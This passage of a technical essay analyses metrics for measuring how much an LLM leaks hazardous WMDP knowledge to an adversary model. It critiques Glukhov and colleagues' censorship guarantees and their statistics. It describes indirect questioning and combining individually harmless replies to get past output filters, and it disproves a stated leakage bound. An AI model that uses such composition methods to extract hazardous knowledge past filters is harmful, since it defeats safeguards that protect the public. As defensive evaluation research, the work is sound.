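The weighting also reduces the effect of extreme readings on the average. If confidence in a correct answer falls from 0.25 to 0.000001, the log gain is −12.4 nats, which lowers the average over 100 questions by 0.12. The difference between 0.000001 and 0.0001 is weak evidence of what the adversary model would do, and it may come from rounding or a quirk of the answer format. IIL is nearly zero at both values.

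An evaluator may also want gains to count for more than losses because misleading a malicious user on one question doesn't undo the damage of informing them on another. A score in which losses offset gains could therefore make a leaky model look safe. But IIL also gives gains more weight when the changes are random, so this argument is reliable only once the evaluator has ruled out noise.

The *quadratic score*, or Brier score, meets the original objection to the log gain without the defects of IIL. It is the sum of the squared differences between the four options' probabilities and their true values, which are 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. The reduction in this sum can serve as a leakage score, and it is proper. The table assumes that the wrong options share the remaining probability equally unless stated otherwise.

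| Case | IIL | Log gain | Reduction in quadratic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 → 0.90 | 1.98 | 2.20 | 1.07 |
| 0.001 → 0.009 | 0.02 | 2.20 | 0.02 |
| Noise: 0.25 → 0.45 or 0.05 | 0.09 | −0.51 | −0.05 |
| Two options left, honest | 0.35 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| Two options left, all on one | 0.69 | −∞ | −0.25 |
| Random option, complete certainty | 0.35 | −∞ | −0.75 |

The quadratic score separates the two ninefold rises almost as sharply as IIL does, and it can't become infinite. It also penalises both kinds of overconfident bet. The evaluator has to record all four probabilities, but these are available anyway when the confidence comes from next-token probabilities. The quadratic score lacks the link to information theory that makes IIL attractive to Glukhov and colleagues, who use IIL to prove limits on leakage. For experiments, it makes sense to report the average log gain and the quadratic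 score alongside IIL, and to publish the pairs of confidences so that others can apply whichever formula they prefer.

### The accuracy of an attacker's belief

The log gain is older than language models. In computer security, the field of *quantitative information flow* measures how much a program's visible output reveals about a secret input. Clarkson, Myers and Schneider argued in *Belief in Information Flow* (2005) that the field should measure the rise in the accuracy of the attacker's belief instead of the fall in the attacker's uncertainty.

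Their example is a program that checks passwords. The password is A, B or C, and a usually reliable informant has told the attacker that it is A. The attacker's belief is 0.98 for A and 0.01 each for B and C, but the password is actually C. The attacker tries A, the program rejects it, and the belief becomes 0.5 each for B and C. The attacker has learned a good deal, but entropy has risen from 0.16 bits to 1 bit, so a measure based on uncertainty would show no leak.

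Clarkson and colleagues instead use the relative entropy between the truth and the attacker's belief. The true distribution assigns probability 1 to the actual password and 0 to everything else, so the sum reduces to log₂(1/b), where b is the attacker's belief in the actual password. The leak is this quantity before the attempt minus the same quantity after it, which equals log₂(p1/p0), the log gain in bits. Here it is log₂(0.5/0.01), or 5.64 bits. They note that this may look surprisingly high, since two bits are enough to store the password. It is that high because the attacker's belief was so wrong that correcting it took a lot of information.

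Relative entropy weights each logarithm by a probability. In this derivation, the evaluator knows the correct answer, so that answer's true probability is 1 and the result is the log gain. IIL instead weights the log gain by the adversary model's own posterior confidence, and uses the answer key only to choose which option to score. IIL is therefore the correct answer's term in a different relative entropy, the sum of p1 × log(p1/p0) over all four options. That sum measures how far the model's belief has moved, whether or not it has moved towards the truth. In the Canberra example, it is 0.84 nats after the helpful exchange and 0.20 after the misleading one.

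Clarkson and colleagues also prove that the gains from a series of attempts add up to the total gain. If the attacker then tries B and fails, the belief in C rises from 0.5 to 1, which adds 1 bit. The total is 6.64 bits, the same as for a single step from 0.01 to 1. IIL doesn't add up this way. The two steps have IILs of 1.96 and 0.69 nats, a total of 2.65, while the single step has an IIL of 4.61. An evaluator who wants to know how much each of several answers contributed should therefore use the log gain.

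In their theory, a negative log gain represents *misinformation*. In their example, a program outputs a secret bit correctly 99 per cent of the time and reverses it otherwise. An attacker who initially gives the true value a probability of 0.5 gains 0.99 bits from a correct output and loses 5.64 bits from a reversed one. Entropy falls by 0.92 bits in both cases. The IIL for the reversed output would be only −0.04 nats, even though the attacker is now almost certain of the wrong value.

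Clarkson, Myers and Schneider (2009) show in the journal version that deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input, cannot misinform. This result does not apply to a target model whose random sampling is switched off, because the 2005 model assumes that the attacker knows the program's source code and updates the belief by the rules of probability. An adversary model has no such knowledge of the target model, so a confidently repeated error can mislead it every time.

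Their formula becomes infinite if the attacker first gives the truth a probability of zero. To prevent this, they suggest a floor for every belief, equal to some fraction ε of an even share. With four options and ε = 0.04, no confidence could be below 0.01, and no log gain could be above 4.61 nats. Applying such a floor to both readings would remove most of the extreme values that make the average log gain unstable. The floor is arbitrary, though, so the evaluator should choose it before seeing the results.

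### The probability of a correct guess

Geoffrey Smith, a computer scientist, criticised information flow measures for a different reason. He argued that an attacker often has only one try, so leakage should be judged by the probability that it succeeds. *Quantifying Leakage in the Presence of Unreliable Sources of Information* (Hamadou, Palamidessi and Sassone, 2016) repeats his comparison of two programs that handle a secret number. The first reveals the whole number if it is a multiple of 8 and otherwise reveals only that it isn't. The second always reveals the last three bits. For a 16-bit number, the second leaks more as measured by the fall in entropy, 3 bits against 2.17. But it gives the attacker only a 1 in 8,192 chance of guessing the number, while the first gives a chance of about 1 in 8.

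Smith's argument lends some support to IIL. Suppose one target model makes the adversary model certain of the answer to one question in eight and adds nothing on the rest, while another raises confidence from 0.25 to 0.297 on every question. The average log gain is 0.17 nats for both. The average IIL is 0.17 for the concentrated leak and 0.05 for the thinly spread one, and most people would agree that the concentrated leak is more dangerous. (The quadratic score hardly separates the two. If the wrong options share the rest equally, it falls by about 0.09 on average in both cases.)

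Smith defines the *vulnerability* of a secret as the probability that the attacker's best guess is right, which is the highest probability in the attacker's distribution. *Quantitative Analysis of Information Leakage in Probabilistic and Nondeterministic Systems* (2011) describes two ways to turn vulnerability into leakage. Smith takes the ratio of the vulnerabilities before and after the attacker sees the output, while Braun and colleagues take the difference. Both average the later vulnerability over the possible outputs.

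For one observed output, here one transcript, *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow* (2025) gives the traditional definition of leakage as the vulnerability after the output minus the vulnerability before. This can give odd results. In the password example, the vulnerability falls from 0.98 to 0.5, so the leakage is −0.48 even though the attacker is closer to the truth. In the Canberra example, the vulnerability rises from 0.5 to 0.8 whether the exchange is helpful or misleading. Vulnerability is calculated as if the attacker's probabilities were right, and a leakage test can't rely on that for an adversary model.

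Hamadou and colleagues fix this with *belief-vulnerability*, the real probability that the attacker's top guess is correct. In one of their examples, the secret is 0, 1, 2 or 3, and the attacker is sure that it is even, but it is odd 96 per cent of the time. The attacker expects to guess correctly half the time, but the real chance is 2 per cent. In a multiple-choice test, the real probability is 1 if the adversary model's top option is correct and 0 if it isn't, so averaging over the questions gives the model's accuracy. The change in accuracy, though coarse, therefore measures how much better an attacker with one try would do.

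Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions*, extend vulnerability to attackers with other goals. A *gain function* g(w, x) states how much the attacker gains from making guess w when the secret is x. The vulnerability becomes the expected gain from the best guess:

V = max over w of the sum over x of p(x) × g(w, x).

If g is 1 for a correct guess and 0 for any other, V is Smith's vulnerability. *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow* (2016) lists other choices of g, including one for an attacker with several tries. With two tries, the adversary model's confidences in the Canberra example give a success probability of 0.7 before the exchange and 0.9 after either version of it. According to *Estimating g-Leakage via Machine Learning* (2020), the gain in location privacy research commonly depends on the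 distance between the guess and the true place, so a near miss receives partial credit.

Gain functions are a more transparent way to express that small probabilities don't matter. Suppose a malicious user can act on an answer or do nothing. Acting on the correct answer gains 1, acting on a wrong one loses 3, and doing nothing gains 0. (The original gain functions run from 0 to 1, but *Quantifying vulnerability of secret generation using hyper-distributions* (2017) allows negative values.) Such a user acts only when their confidence in an answer is above 0.75. A rise from 0.1 to 0.9 in their confidence in the correct answer therefore leads to a successful action, and a rise from 0.001 to 0.009 doesn't. If the evaluator checks each action against the answer key, the score is also proper, because true probabilities lead to the best choice of action. The loss of 3 is an assumption about the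 user, but readers can see and dispute it, whereas similar assumptions in IIL are hidden in the formula.

The same 2017 work also shows why a theorist might want a formula that curves upwards. It states that the average leakage over all outputs is guaranteed to be non-negative if and only if the measure of vulnerability is convex, meaning that it curves upwards or is straight. The upward curve of IIL likewise keeps the average score from being negative when the average p1 equals p0. In the theory, any spread in the later beliefs reflects information because the attacker updates correctly, but in an experiment some of the spread is noise, and the upward curve then causes the bias.

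*An Operational Approach to Information Leakage via Generalized Gain Functions* (2022) is closer in form to IIL because it applies a gain function to the probability of a correct guess. It measures how many times larger the attacker's expected gain becomes once they see the output.

### Information that a limited observer can use

All of these measures describe what an attacker believes, but an adversary model is also limited in what it can work out from a text. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) starts with the example of an encrypted message. The message is useless to a reader without the key, but in classical information theory it contains as much information as the original, because unlimited computation could decrypt it.

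Their measure, *V-information*, depends on a set V of prediction models that the observer is able to use. The uncertainty about an answer Y is the lowest average of −log p that any model in V can reach, where p is the probability it gives the correct answer. If X is the text and ∅ stands for no text, then

V-information = uncertainty about Y given ∅ − uncertainty about Y given X.

If V contains every possible model, V-information is the classical measure, *mutual information*. Processing a text can never increase the mutual information in it, but when V is limited, processing can increase the V-information, as when someone decrypts a message. This helps explain why the adversary model in the 2024 preprint did well after consulting a copy of itself. The copy had no knowledge that the adversary model lacked, but its written answers may have put that knowledge into a form the adversary model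 could use.

Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2022), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, apply the idea to single questions. They train one copy of a model to predict answers from the text and another to predict them without it. The *pointwise V-information* of a question is

PVI = log₂(probability of the correct answer with the text) − log₂(probability without it).

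This is again the log gain in bits. The next table compares the older measures on the Canberra example. The PVI is calculated as if the two readings came from the two trained copies.

| Measure | Helpful exchange | Misleading exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in entropy | 0.74 bits | 0.74 bits |
| Accuracy of belief (Clarkson and colleagues) | 2 bits | −1 bit |
| Vulnerability, one try | +0.3 | +0.3 |
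| Vulnerability, two tries | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Favourite guess checked against the key (Hamadou and colleagues) | +1 | 0 |
| Acting only above 0.75, checked against the key | +1 | −3 |
| PVI (Ethayarajh and colleagues) | 2 bits | −1 bit |

V-information is never negative because Xu and colleagues require that the observer be able to ignore the text, a condition they call *optional ignorance*. The adversary model in a leakage test has not been trained to use transcripts, so it may not ignore useless ones. Its average log gain can therefore be negative even if the transcripts contain information that a better reader could use. A low score shows that this adversary model gained little, but does not necessarily mean that the target model revealed little.

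Ethayarajh and colleagues also provide evidence that logarithmic scores can show changes that accuracy does not show. They trained four models for ten rounds to decide whether one sentence follows from another. By the last round, V-information on new examples was at its lowest for every model, while accuracy had dropped only slightly from its peak. The models' confidence in the correct answers had fallen long before they began to choose wrong ones. A leakage test that counted only correct answers could miss the same kind of change.

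On three datasets, they found that predictions started to be wrong when the PVI fell below about 0.5 bits. That threshold doesn't apply to WMDP, because their tasks had two or three possible answers and WMDP questions have four. From a starting confidence of 0.25, a gain of 0.5 bits raises the confidence only to 0.35, so another option could still be more probable. A gain of 1 bit raises it to 0.5, and above that the correct option is certain to be the most probable.

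Very negative values can also help find labeling errors. Ethayarajh and colleagues looked at the examples with the lowest PVI in a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences and found that some had the wrong label. A leakage test could use the log gain in the same way to find errors in the answer key. If a good transcript sharply lowers the adversary model's confidence in the answer marked correct, an expert should check the question. These cases would not stand out under IIL, because its value for them is close to zero.

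## Expected leakage over several answers, and limits on it

IIL scores the one transcript that the adversary model happened to receive. A target model that chooses its words partly at random could have given other answers to the same questions, so a provider who wants to promise in advance that a model leaks little has to average over all of them. Glukhov and colleagues define this average as follows, where h is a possible transcript and P(h) is the probability that the target model produces it:

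expected leakage = sum over h of P(h) × [sum over harmful answers a of p1(a) × log(p1(a)/p0(a))].

The adversary's confidence in answer a is p0(a) before the exchange and p1(a) after reading h. In the multiple-choice test, only the correct option counts as harmful, so the part in square brackets is the IIL.

### Why only harmful answers count

If the sum ran over all answers, the formula would give the mutual information between the transcript and the answer, which measures how much the transcript reveals about the answer, whether or not that answer is harmful. Suppose an adversary starts with a probability of 0.25 on each of four options and ends up certain of a harmless one. The sum over all four options is log 4, or 1.39 nats, and the harmful option contributes nothing to it. Glukhov and colleagues consider this outcome acceptable for the provider, but under a limit on mutual information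 it would count as a failure of the defence.

The restriction also allows harmless information. Suppose the adversary assigns probability 0.2 to the harmful answer and 0.4 to each of two harmless answers. The target model's reply always rules out one of the harmless answers and leaves the harmful one at 0.2. The mutual information is 0.8 × log 2, or 0.55 nats, but the expected leakage is zero. A filter that limited mutual information would have to suppress this reply, even though it doesn't raise the adversary's confidence in the harmful answer.

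### Why the average cannot be negative in theory

Expected leakage to a consistent Bayesian adversary is never negative. Such an adversary updates by the rules of probability, so the average of p1 over the possible transcripts equals p0. With one harmful answer, IIL is convex in p1, so its average is at least its value at p1 = p0, which is zero.

A measured average can still be negative, for example −0.09 nats if a target model lowers the adversary model's confidence in the correct answer from 0.25 to 0.10 on every question. A consistent Bayesian couldn't be misled so regularly, because it would expect the errors and discount them. The proof also requires the adversary's expectations about the transcripts to match the probabilities P(h). Without random sampling, the target model can produce only one transcript, so the formula reduces to the IIL for that transcript, which can be positive or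 negative.

Measured average leakage can be much higher than the theoretical limit on expected leakage. Suppose p0 is 0.25 and the reply always reveals whether the harmful answer is true. In a benchmark the harmful answer is true on every question, so the evaluator records 1.39 nats each time. The Bayesian doesn't know this in advance and expects to gain 1.39 nats with probability 0.25 and nothing otherwise, so the expected leakage is 0.35 nats. In general, with one harmful answer, the expected leakage of a consistent Bayesian is at most −p0 × log p0, which is never more than 1/e, or about 0.37 nats. The highest average IIL in the October 2024 revision is 0.95, far above this limit. An evaluator therefore can't check a theoretical limit on expected leakage by comparing it directly with a measured average.

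### A limit for each answer

Glukhov and colleagues propose a guarantee that limits expected leakage to ε. A filter satisfies it if a single answer leaks at most ε on average, for every question the adversary could ask and all prior beliefs in a specified collection. They call such a filter an information censorship mechanism.

They also define the guarantee for k answers together, but point out that the number of combinations to check quickly becomes unmanageable. A user can also put each question in a new conversation, so the filter can't rely on remembering earlier ones. They therefore try to derive a limit for k answers from the limit for one:

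expected leakage of k answers ≤ kε + dependence term.

The dependence term measures how strongly each answer is related to the earlier ones once the adversary's answer to the harmful question is fixed. It is a conditional mutual information, except that it sums only over harmful answers, as expected leakage does. According to Glukhov and colleagues, the term is zero if, given the true answer, the target model's answers are independent or fully determined. The total leakage is then the sum of the leakage from each answer.

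A small invented example shows that this bound is false as stated. The target model gives two yes/no answers. Each is "yes" half the time, and they differ with probability 0.1. The harmful answer is true exactly when they differ, so the adversary's initial confidence, p0, is 0.1. Seeing only one of the answers leaves that confidence unchanged, so it leaks nothing, but seeing both reveals whether the harmful answer is true. With probability 0.1 the adversary's confidence rises to 1, for an IIL of log 10, and otherwise it falls to zero, for an IIL of zero. The expected leakage is 0.1 × log 10, or 0.23 nats.

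Neither reply leaks anything by itself, so ε can be arbitrarily small. When the harmful answer is true, the replies are "yes, no" or "no, yes" with equal probability, so each reply reveals the other and their mutual information is log 2. The dependence term is 0.1 × log 2, or 0.07 nats. With ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.09 nats, but the actual leakage is 0.23 nats.

The error is in the last step of the proof. This step requires a certain sum to be non-negative, and it equates the sum with the mutual information between the new answer and the earlier ones, which is never negative. The two are equal only if the sum includes the harmless answers, which the definitions exclude. In the example, the sum is 0.37 with the harmless answers and −0.16 without them, and the bound falls short by the same 0.16.

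Using ordinary conditional mutual information as the dependence term fixes this example, because the harmless case then adds 0.9 × log 2 and the term becomes 0.69. This fix doesn't work in general, as the next table shows with questions that distinguish more cases. The middle column splits the harmless answer "they agree" into "both yes" and "both no", and the last column also splits the harmful answer in two. All the bounds use the smallest ε that the two replies satisfy.

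| In nats | Differ or agree | Harmless answer split | Both split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage of each reply alone | 0 | 0 | 0.07 |
| Leakage of both replies together | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| Bound as stated | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Bound with ordinary dependence term | 0.69 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Bound with ordinary mutual information throughout | 0.69 | 1.32 | 1.39 |

In the last column, the true answer fully determines both replies, so their leakage should add up. Each reply leaks 0.07 nats, but together they leak 0.30 nats.

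Only the bottom row is always safe. It requires ordinary mutual information in every term, including the limit for a single answer, so that limit would again restrict harmless information. In the middle column, for example, each reply carries 0.62 nats of mutual information, all of it harmless on its own. With this theorem, a provider can have a limit that ignores harmless information or one that adds up reliably over several answers, but not both.

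Researchers in data privacy have met the same difficulty. Glukhov and colleagues adapted their bound from *Pufferfish Privacy* (Nuradha and Goldfeld, 2022), which studies a generalisation of differential privacy in which the data holder chooses which secrets to protect and which assumptions to make about the data. The paper notes that two releases can each satisfy such a guarantee but together violate it. Its own version, which does carry over to several releases, uses ordinary conditional mutual information between the output and the secret, given what is already public. *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy* (2026) instead requires each release also to satisfy differential privacy at a strict enough level, which makes the joint guarantee no weaker than the sum of the separate ones.

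Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, ask the reverse question of how many replies an adversary needs. They measure a reply's leakage by the ordinary mutual information I, in bits, between the reply and the property the adversary wants to learn. They argue that the adversary needs at least log₂(1/δ)/I replies to reduce the probability of error to δ, which is about 66 replies at 0.1 bits per reply and an error of 1 per cent. The formula can't be a strict minimum, because a single reply that settles a yes/no property carries 1 bit and leaves no error, yet the formula gives almost seven replies for an error of 1 per cent. It is more plausible as a rule of thumb for noisy replies that each reveal a little. The theory also assumes that the replies are independent once the property is fixed. This assumption fails in the example above, where each reply alone carries no information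 about whether the two differ, so the formula would give infinitely many replies when two are enough.

### Withholding answers at random

For a single answer, there is a simple filter that meets the limit. It releases the target model's answer with probability t and otherwise returns a safe string, such as an empty reply. The idea comes from a technique that Mangat proposed in 1994 for surveys on sensitive subjects. Glukhov and colleagues set

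t = ε / (worst-case expected leakage of one answer),

or t = 1 if the worst case is already below ε. Suppose a question has four equally likely answers, all of them harmful to know, and the target model's reply reveals which is right. The expected leakage is log 4, or about 1.4 nats. For ε = 0.1 the filter may release 0.1/1.4 of the answers, about 7 per cent. This works because an empty reply is uninformative when chance alone decides whether to send it. If the target model also refuses some questions because of their content, the refusals themselves may be informative.

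The limit holds only on average. If 1,000 users each ask once, about 71 receive the whole answer, a leak of 1.4 nats, and the others get nothing. Differential privacy is stricter, because in its basic form it limits what any single output can reveal.

Repetition weakens the protection further. If the filter makes a fresh random choice each time, a user who asks the same question ten times has a 52 per cent chance of at least one release, and the expected leakage rises to about 0.73 nats. A provider who simply added up the expected leakage from each answer would have to release only about 1.2 per cent of answers to keep the total for six at 0.1 nats. Even then, addition isn't always safe. In the yes/no example, neither reply leaks anything alone, so the filter sets t = 1 and releases both every time, although together they do leak information.

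### The cost to honest users

If an empty reply is worth nothing to an honest user, the filter reduces the model's usefulness to the same fraction t, here 7 per cent. The worst case covers every possible question, so a single t applies to all of them, and someone who asks for a bread recipe also gets an empty reply 93 per cent of the time. A provider could apply the filter only to risky questions, but recognising them is hard when the danger comes from combining individually harmless answers.

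Glukhov and colleagues also prove a more general limit that applies to any filter meeting the guarantee. They measure an honest user's benefit by the mutual information between the reply and the answer the user wants. This benefit can't exceed the sum of three quantities:

- the limit ε;
- the entropy of the user's answer that would remain if the harmful answer were known;
- what the reply reveals about harmless answers to the adversary's question.

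The limit uses whichever harmful question and adversary make this sum smallest. Suppose an honest user's question has four equally likely answers, and knowing the harmful answer would narrow them to two. The second quantity is then 0.69 nats. If every answer to the adversary's question is harmful, the third quantity is zero, and with ε = 0.1 the user can learn at most 0.69 + 0.1 = 0.79 of the possible 1.39 nats. If the two questions are unrelated, the second quantity is the full 1.39 nats, and the guarantee doesn't reduce what the user can learn. If they are the same question, the user can learn at most 0.1 nats.

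This is a more convincing account of the trade-off than the 7 per cent figure, which comes from a crude filter. In this account, the loss falls on people whose legitimate questions overlap with dangerous ones, such as researchers in the same field. But it is only an upper limit, and practical filters may not come close to it.

### Why nobody can measure the worst case

To set t, the provider has to know the worst-case leakage over every adversary in the collection and every question the adversary could ask. The questions are strings of text, and there are far too many to try. The adversaries also differ in what they already know, and someone who lacks only one fact may get the whole answer from a reply that a beginner would learn nothing from.

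Experiments can miss the worst case, so the highest leakage they find is only a lower bound on it, even apart from sampling error and the mismatch with measured IIL. A provider that promised at most 0.1 nats per answer and found at most 0.5 nats in testing would release 20 per cent of the answers. If the true worst case were 1.4 nats, it would leak up to 0.28 nats per answer. Stronger adversary models would raise the lower bound without showing how far it remained below the true worst case.

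A provider can use the theoretical ceiling instead of measuring leakage. For a question with one harmful answer, a consistent Bayesian can't expect to gain more than 0.37 nats, so with ε = 0.1 the provider can safely release 27 per cent of single answers. For open questions, the ceiling rises with the number of harmful answers. With 1,000 of them it is log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, so the filter could release only 1.4 per cent. If nobody can list the harmful answers, there is no usable ceiling.

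## The experiments and their statistical tests

Glukhov and colleagues have published two leakage experiments. The October 2024 revision of their preprint covers 99 questions and reports averages, standard errors and significance tests. The 2025 conference version covers 744 questions and more models, but it presents the leakage results in charts and discusses them without standard errors or tests, so the smaller experiment is easier to check.

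### The October 2024 experiment

The target model was Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a large open model from Meta, behind filters that could block a question or a reply. The two adversary models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, were about a tenth of its size. Glukhov and colleagues used the WMDP questions that an automatic filter flagged as unsafe, 35 in biology and 64 in chemistry. The adversary model consulted the target model either *indirectly* or *directly*, normally with six exchanges per run. Each question had five runs, which could differ because the models' word choice was partly random.

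The table gives the average IIL and its standard error.

| Adversary model | Way of questioning | Biology | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Indirect | 0.95 ± 0.22 | 0.48 ± 0.10 |
| Mistral-7B | Direct | 0.43 ± 0.12 | 0.32 ± 0.12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Indirect | 0.59 ± 0.09 | 0.38 ± 0.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Direct | 0.28 ± 0.06 | 0.16 ± 0.04 |

A *standard error* estimates how far an average would typically move if someone repeated the experiment with new questions of the same kind. The usual 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the average. If the method's assumptions hold, 95 per cent of such intervals contain the true value.

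All eight averages are more than 2.6 standard errors above zero. This is weaker evidence of a gain than it would be for most scores, because noise alone gives IIL a positive average and the experiment had no control condition to show how large that average would be. Comparing the two ways of questioning is more informative because noise affects both, though perhaps not equally.

The standard errors also show that leakage varied widely between questions. Multiplying 0.22 by the square root of 35 gives a standard deviation of about 1.3, larger than the average of 0.95. A bell curve with that average and standard deviation would put about 15 per cent of the questions below −0.37, the lowest possible IIL. The real distribution must therefore be lopsided, with a few very high scores, which matters for every method that assumes a bell curve.

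### Question effects and run noise

Five runs on each of 35 questions produce 175 scores, but these provide less evidence than 175 independent scores would. If a question is easy to answer with the target model's help, all five of its runs will tend to score high.

Glukhov and colleagues allowed for this with a linear *mixed-effects model*. They don't list its terms, but the simplest model that suits the design is

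score of one run = mean + question effect + run noise.

The mean is the average leakage over all questions of this kind. The question effect is how far one question's usual score lies above or below that mean, and it is the same in all five runs. Run noise is the part of a question's score that changes from run to run. The model is called "mixed" because it treats the mean as a fixed unknown number and the question effects as random draws from a larger population of questions.

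If τ is the spread (standard deviation) of the question effects and σ is the spread of the run noise, then for n questions with K runs each

standard error = √(τ²/n + σ²/(nK)).

With 35 questions, 5 runs of each and both spreads equal to 1, the standard error is √(1/35 + 1/175), or 0.185. An evaluator who treated the 175 runs as independent would calculate √(2/175), or 0.107, and report an interval about 58% as wide as it should be. The next table compares other designs with the same spreads.

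| Questions | Runs per question | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 1 | 35 | 0.239 |
| 35 | 5 | 175 | 0.185 |
| 35 | 100 | 3,500 | 0.170 |
| 70 | 5 | 350 | 0.131 |
| 175 | 1 | 175 | 0.107 |

Extra runs soon stop helping because they reduce only the noise between runs. If more questions are available, the evaluator should add those before adding runs.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) applies this approach to language-model benchmarks. Miller divides the variance of a score into a part from the choice of questions and a part from the randomness in the model's answers. He recommends averaging the runs of each question, then calculating the standard error across those averages. When every question has the same number of runs, this gives the same result as the mixed-effects model above. The mixed-effects model is still useful if some runs fail, and it estimates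 τ and σ separately, so the evaluator can see whether more runs would help.

Miller also recommends using next-token probabilities where possible, because they remove the noise of sampling an answer. A leakage score already uses these probabilities for the adversary model's final answer. The transcript is still noisy, and only repeated consultations can average out that noise.

A *hierarchical Bayesian model* has the same layers, but it begins with a probability distribution for each unknown quantity and updates it with the data. Unlike a standard error, it can then give the probability that, for example, the average leakage is above 0.3. *LearnLM* (2024), an evaluation of a Google model for tutoring, used hierarchical regressions because each participant and each expert assessed every system several times. Treating those assessments as independent would have made the results look more certain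 than they were.

Models with question effects also give better estimates for single questions, by pulling extreme scores towards the average. Suppose the average is 0.5, the spread between questions and the spread between runs of the same question are both 1, and one question scores 3. After a single run, the best estimate of that question's usual score is 1.75, halfway between 0.5 and 3. If 3 is the average of five runs, the estimate is 2.58. An evaluator who wants to know which questions leak most should rank these estimates, because ranking single scores mostly picks out lucky runs.

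The right standard error also depends on what the evaluator wants to know. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a February 2026 announcement from NIST, the American standards institute, distinguishes *benchmark accuracy* (performance on the questions in the benchmark) from *generalized accuracy* (performance on all similar questions). The same distinction applies to leakage. In the example with 35 questions and 5 runs, the standard error is 0.185 for similar questions in general. For those 35 questions alone it is √(1/175), or 0.076, because the choice of questions no longer adds uncertainty.

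A provider cares about hazardous knowledge in general, so the larger figure is usually the right one. Even that figure depends on the questions being a random sample of the wider population. A particular filter flagged the 35 biology questions, so it is hard to say what population they represent.

NIST analysed 22 language models on three benchmarks using *generalized linear mixed models*, which extend the model above to right-or-wrong answers. The language models averaged about 83 per cent on two of the tasks, but they answered each question more consistently on one than on the other. On the more consistent task, the variation was mostly between questions. Two target models with the same average IIL could differ in the same way. One might leak the same few answers every time, while the other occasionally leaked almost any answer. A user who could ask repeatedly would get more answers from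 the second.

### The four comparisons

Glukhov and colleagues used two-sample t-tests to compare the indirect way with the direct way, once for each adversary model and subject. A *t-test* divides the difference between two averages by its standard error. The *p-value* is the probability of a difference at least this large in either direction if the two ways really leaked equally. By convention, a result with a p-value below 0.05 is called "significant".

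The published averages are enough to recompute the tests approximately. For Mistral in biology, the difference is 0.95 − 0.43 = 0.52 and its standard error is √(0.22² + 0.12²) = 0.25. Their ratio is about 2.1, which gives a p-value of 0.038 under a normal distribution.

| Comparison | Difference | 95% interval | Published p | Recomputed p | Published p after Holm's correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
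| Mistral, biology | 0.52 | 0.03 to 1.01 | 0.034 | 0.038 | 0.068 |
| Mistral, chemistry | 0.16 | −0.15 to 0.47 | 0.317 | 0.31 | 0.317 |
| Llama, biology | 0.31 | 0.10 to 0.52 | 0.0055 | 0.004 | 0.017 |
| Llama, chemistry | 0.22 | 0.09 to 0.35 | 0.0004 | 0.0006 | 0.0016 |

The published and recomputed values match to within rounding. This suggests that Glukhov and colleagues used two-sided tests, which are stricter than one-sided ones, and didn't treat the five runs of a question as independent.

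They didn't correct for the number of tests. If the two ways leaked equally in every case and the four tests were independent, there would still be a 19 per cent chance of at least one p-value below 0.05. Holm's method keeps this chance at 5 per cent or less, whether or not the tests are independent. It compares the smallest of the four p-values with 0.05/4, the next with 0.05/3, then 0.05/2 and finally 0.05, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Here 0.0004 is below 0.0125 and 0.0055 is below 0.0167, but 0.034 is above 0.025, so only the two Llama results remain significant.

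The way of questioning may also matter for Mistral. In chemistry, the two models' differences are similar, at 0.16 and 0.22, but only Llama's is significant because its standard error is 0.06, compared with a standard error of 0.16 for Mistral. In biology, Mistral's difference is larger than Llama's but is not significant after the correction.

The general claim that the indirect way leaks more has stronger support when the four differences are averaged than when each is tested separately. Their average is 0.30. The two adversary models answered questions from the same set, so their results may be correlated, but even with perfect correlation the standard error of the average would be at most 0.105. The p-value would then be about 0.004. If Glukhov and colleagues had planned this in advance as a single test, they wouldn't have needed a correction for multiple tests.

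### Paired, permutation and bootstrap tests

A two-sample test treats the two sets of scores as if they came from unrelated questions. In fact both ways used the same questions, so the evaluator can subtract one score from the other for each question and test the average difference. This is a *paired test*. Miller gives its standard error as

√(a² + b² − 2rab),

where a and b are the two standard errors and r is the correlation between the scores across questions. When r is positive, the paired test has a smaller standard error than the two-sample test.

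The correlation in a leakage test is probably positive, because for a given adversary model and question, both ways start from the same p0, which sets the highest score that either can reach. If r were 0.5, the p-value for Mistral in biology would fall from 0.038 to 0.006. Three of the four comparisons would then survive Holm's method, and an r of about 0.2 would be enough for this. Mistral's p-value in chemistry would fall below 0.05 only if r were at least about 0.74. Glukhov and colleagues therefore leave part of the design out of their tests, but this mistake probably understates the evidence for their conclusion.

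Paired t-tests assume that the average difference between pairs is normally distributed. *Not All Claims are Created Equal* (2019), a guide to statistical tests for language research, lists permutation and bootstrap methods as the alternatives that don't assume a particular distribution.

An invented example with six questions shows how a permutation test works. The differences in favour of the indirect way are 0.9, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and −0.1, which add up to 1.8. If the two ways were equivalent, each difference would be equally likely to be positive or negative, which gives 64 possible combinations of signs. Of these, 3 give a total of 1.8 or more and another 3 give −1.8 or less, so the p-value is 6/64, or about 0.09. With 35 questions there are too many combinations to list, so a computer draws several thousand at random.

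To estimate an interval, a bootstrap draws 35 questions from the original 35, allowing repeats, and calculates the average difference. It does this thousands of times and reports the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the results. In both methods, the evaluator must keep the five runs of each question together, because separating them would again treat the 175 scores as independent.

Neither method can correct for questions missing from the sample. Suppose one question in 50 has an IIL of 8.2, which adds 0.16 to the true average. A sample of 35 has a 49 per cent chance of containing no such question. The bootstrap will then produce a narrow interval around an average that is too low, with no sign of the problem in the data.

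### Small samples

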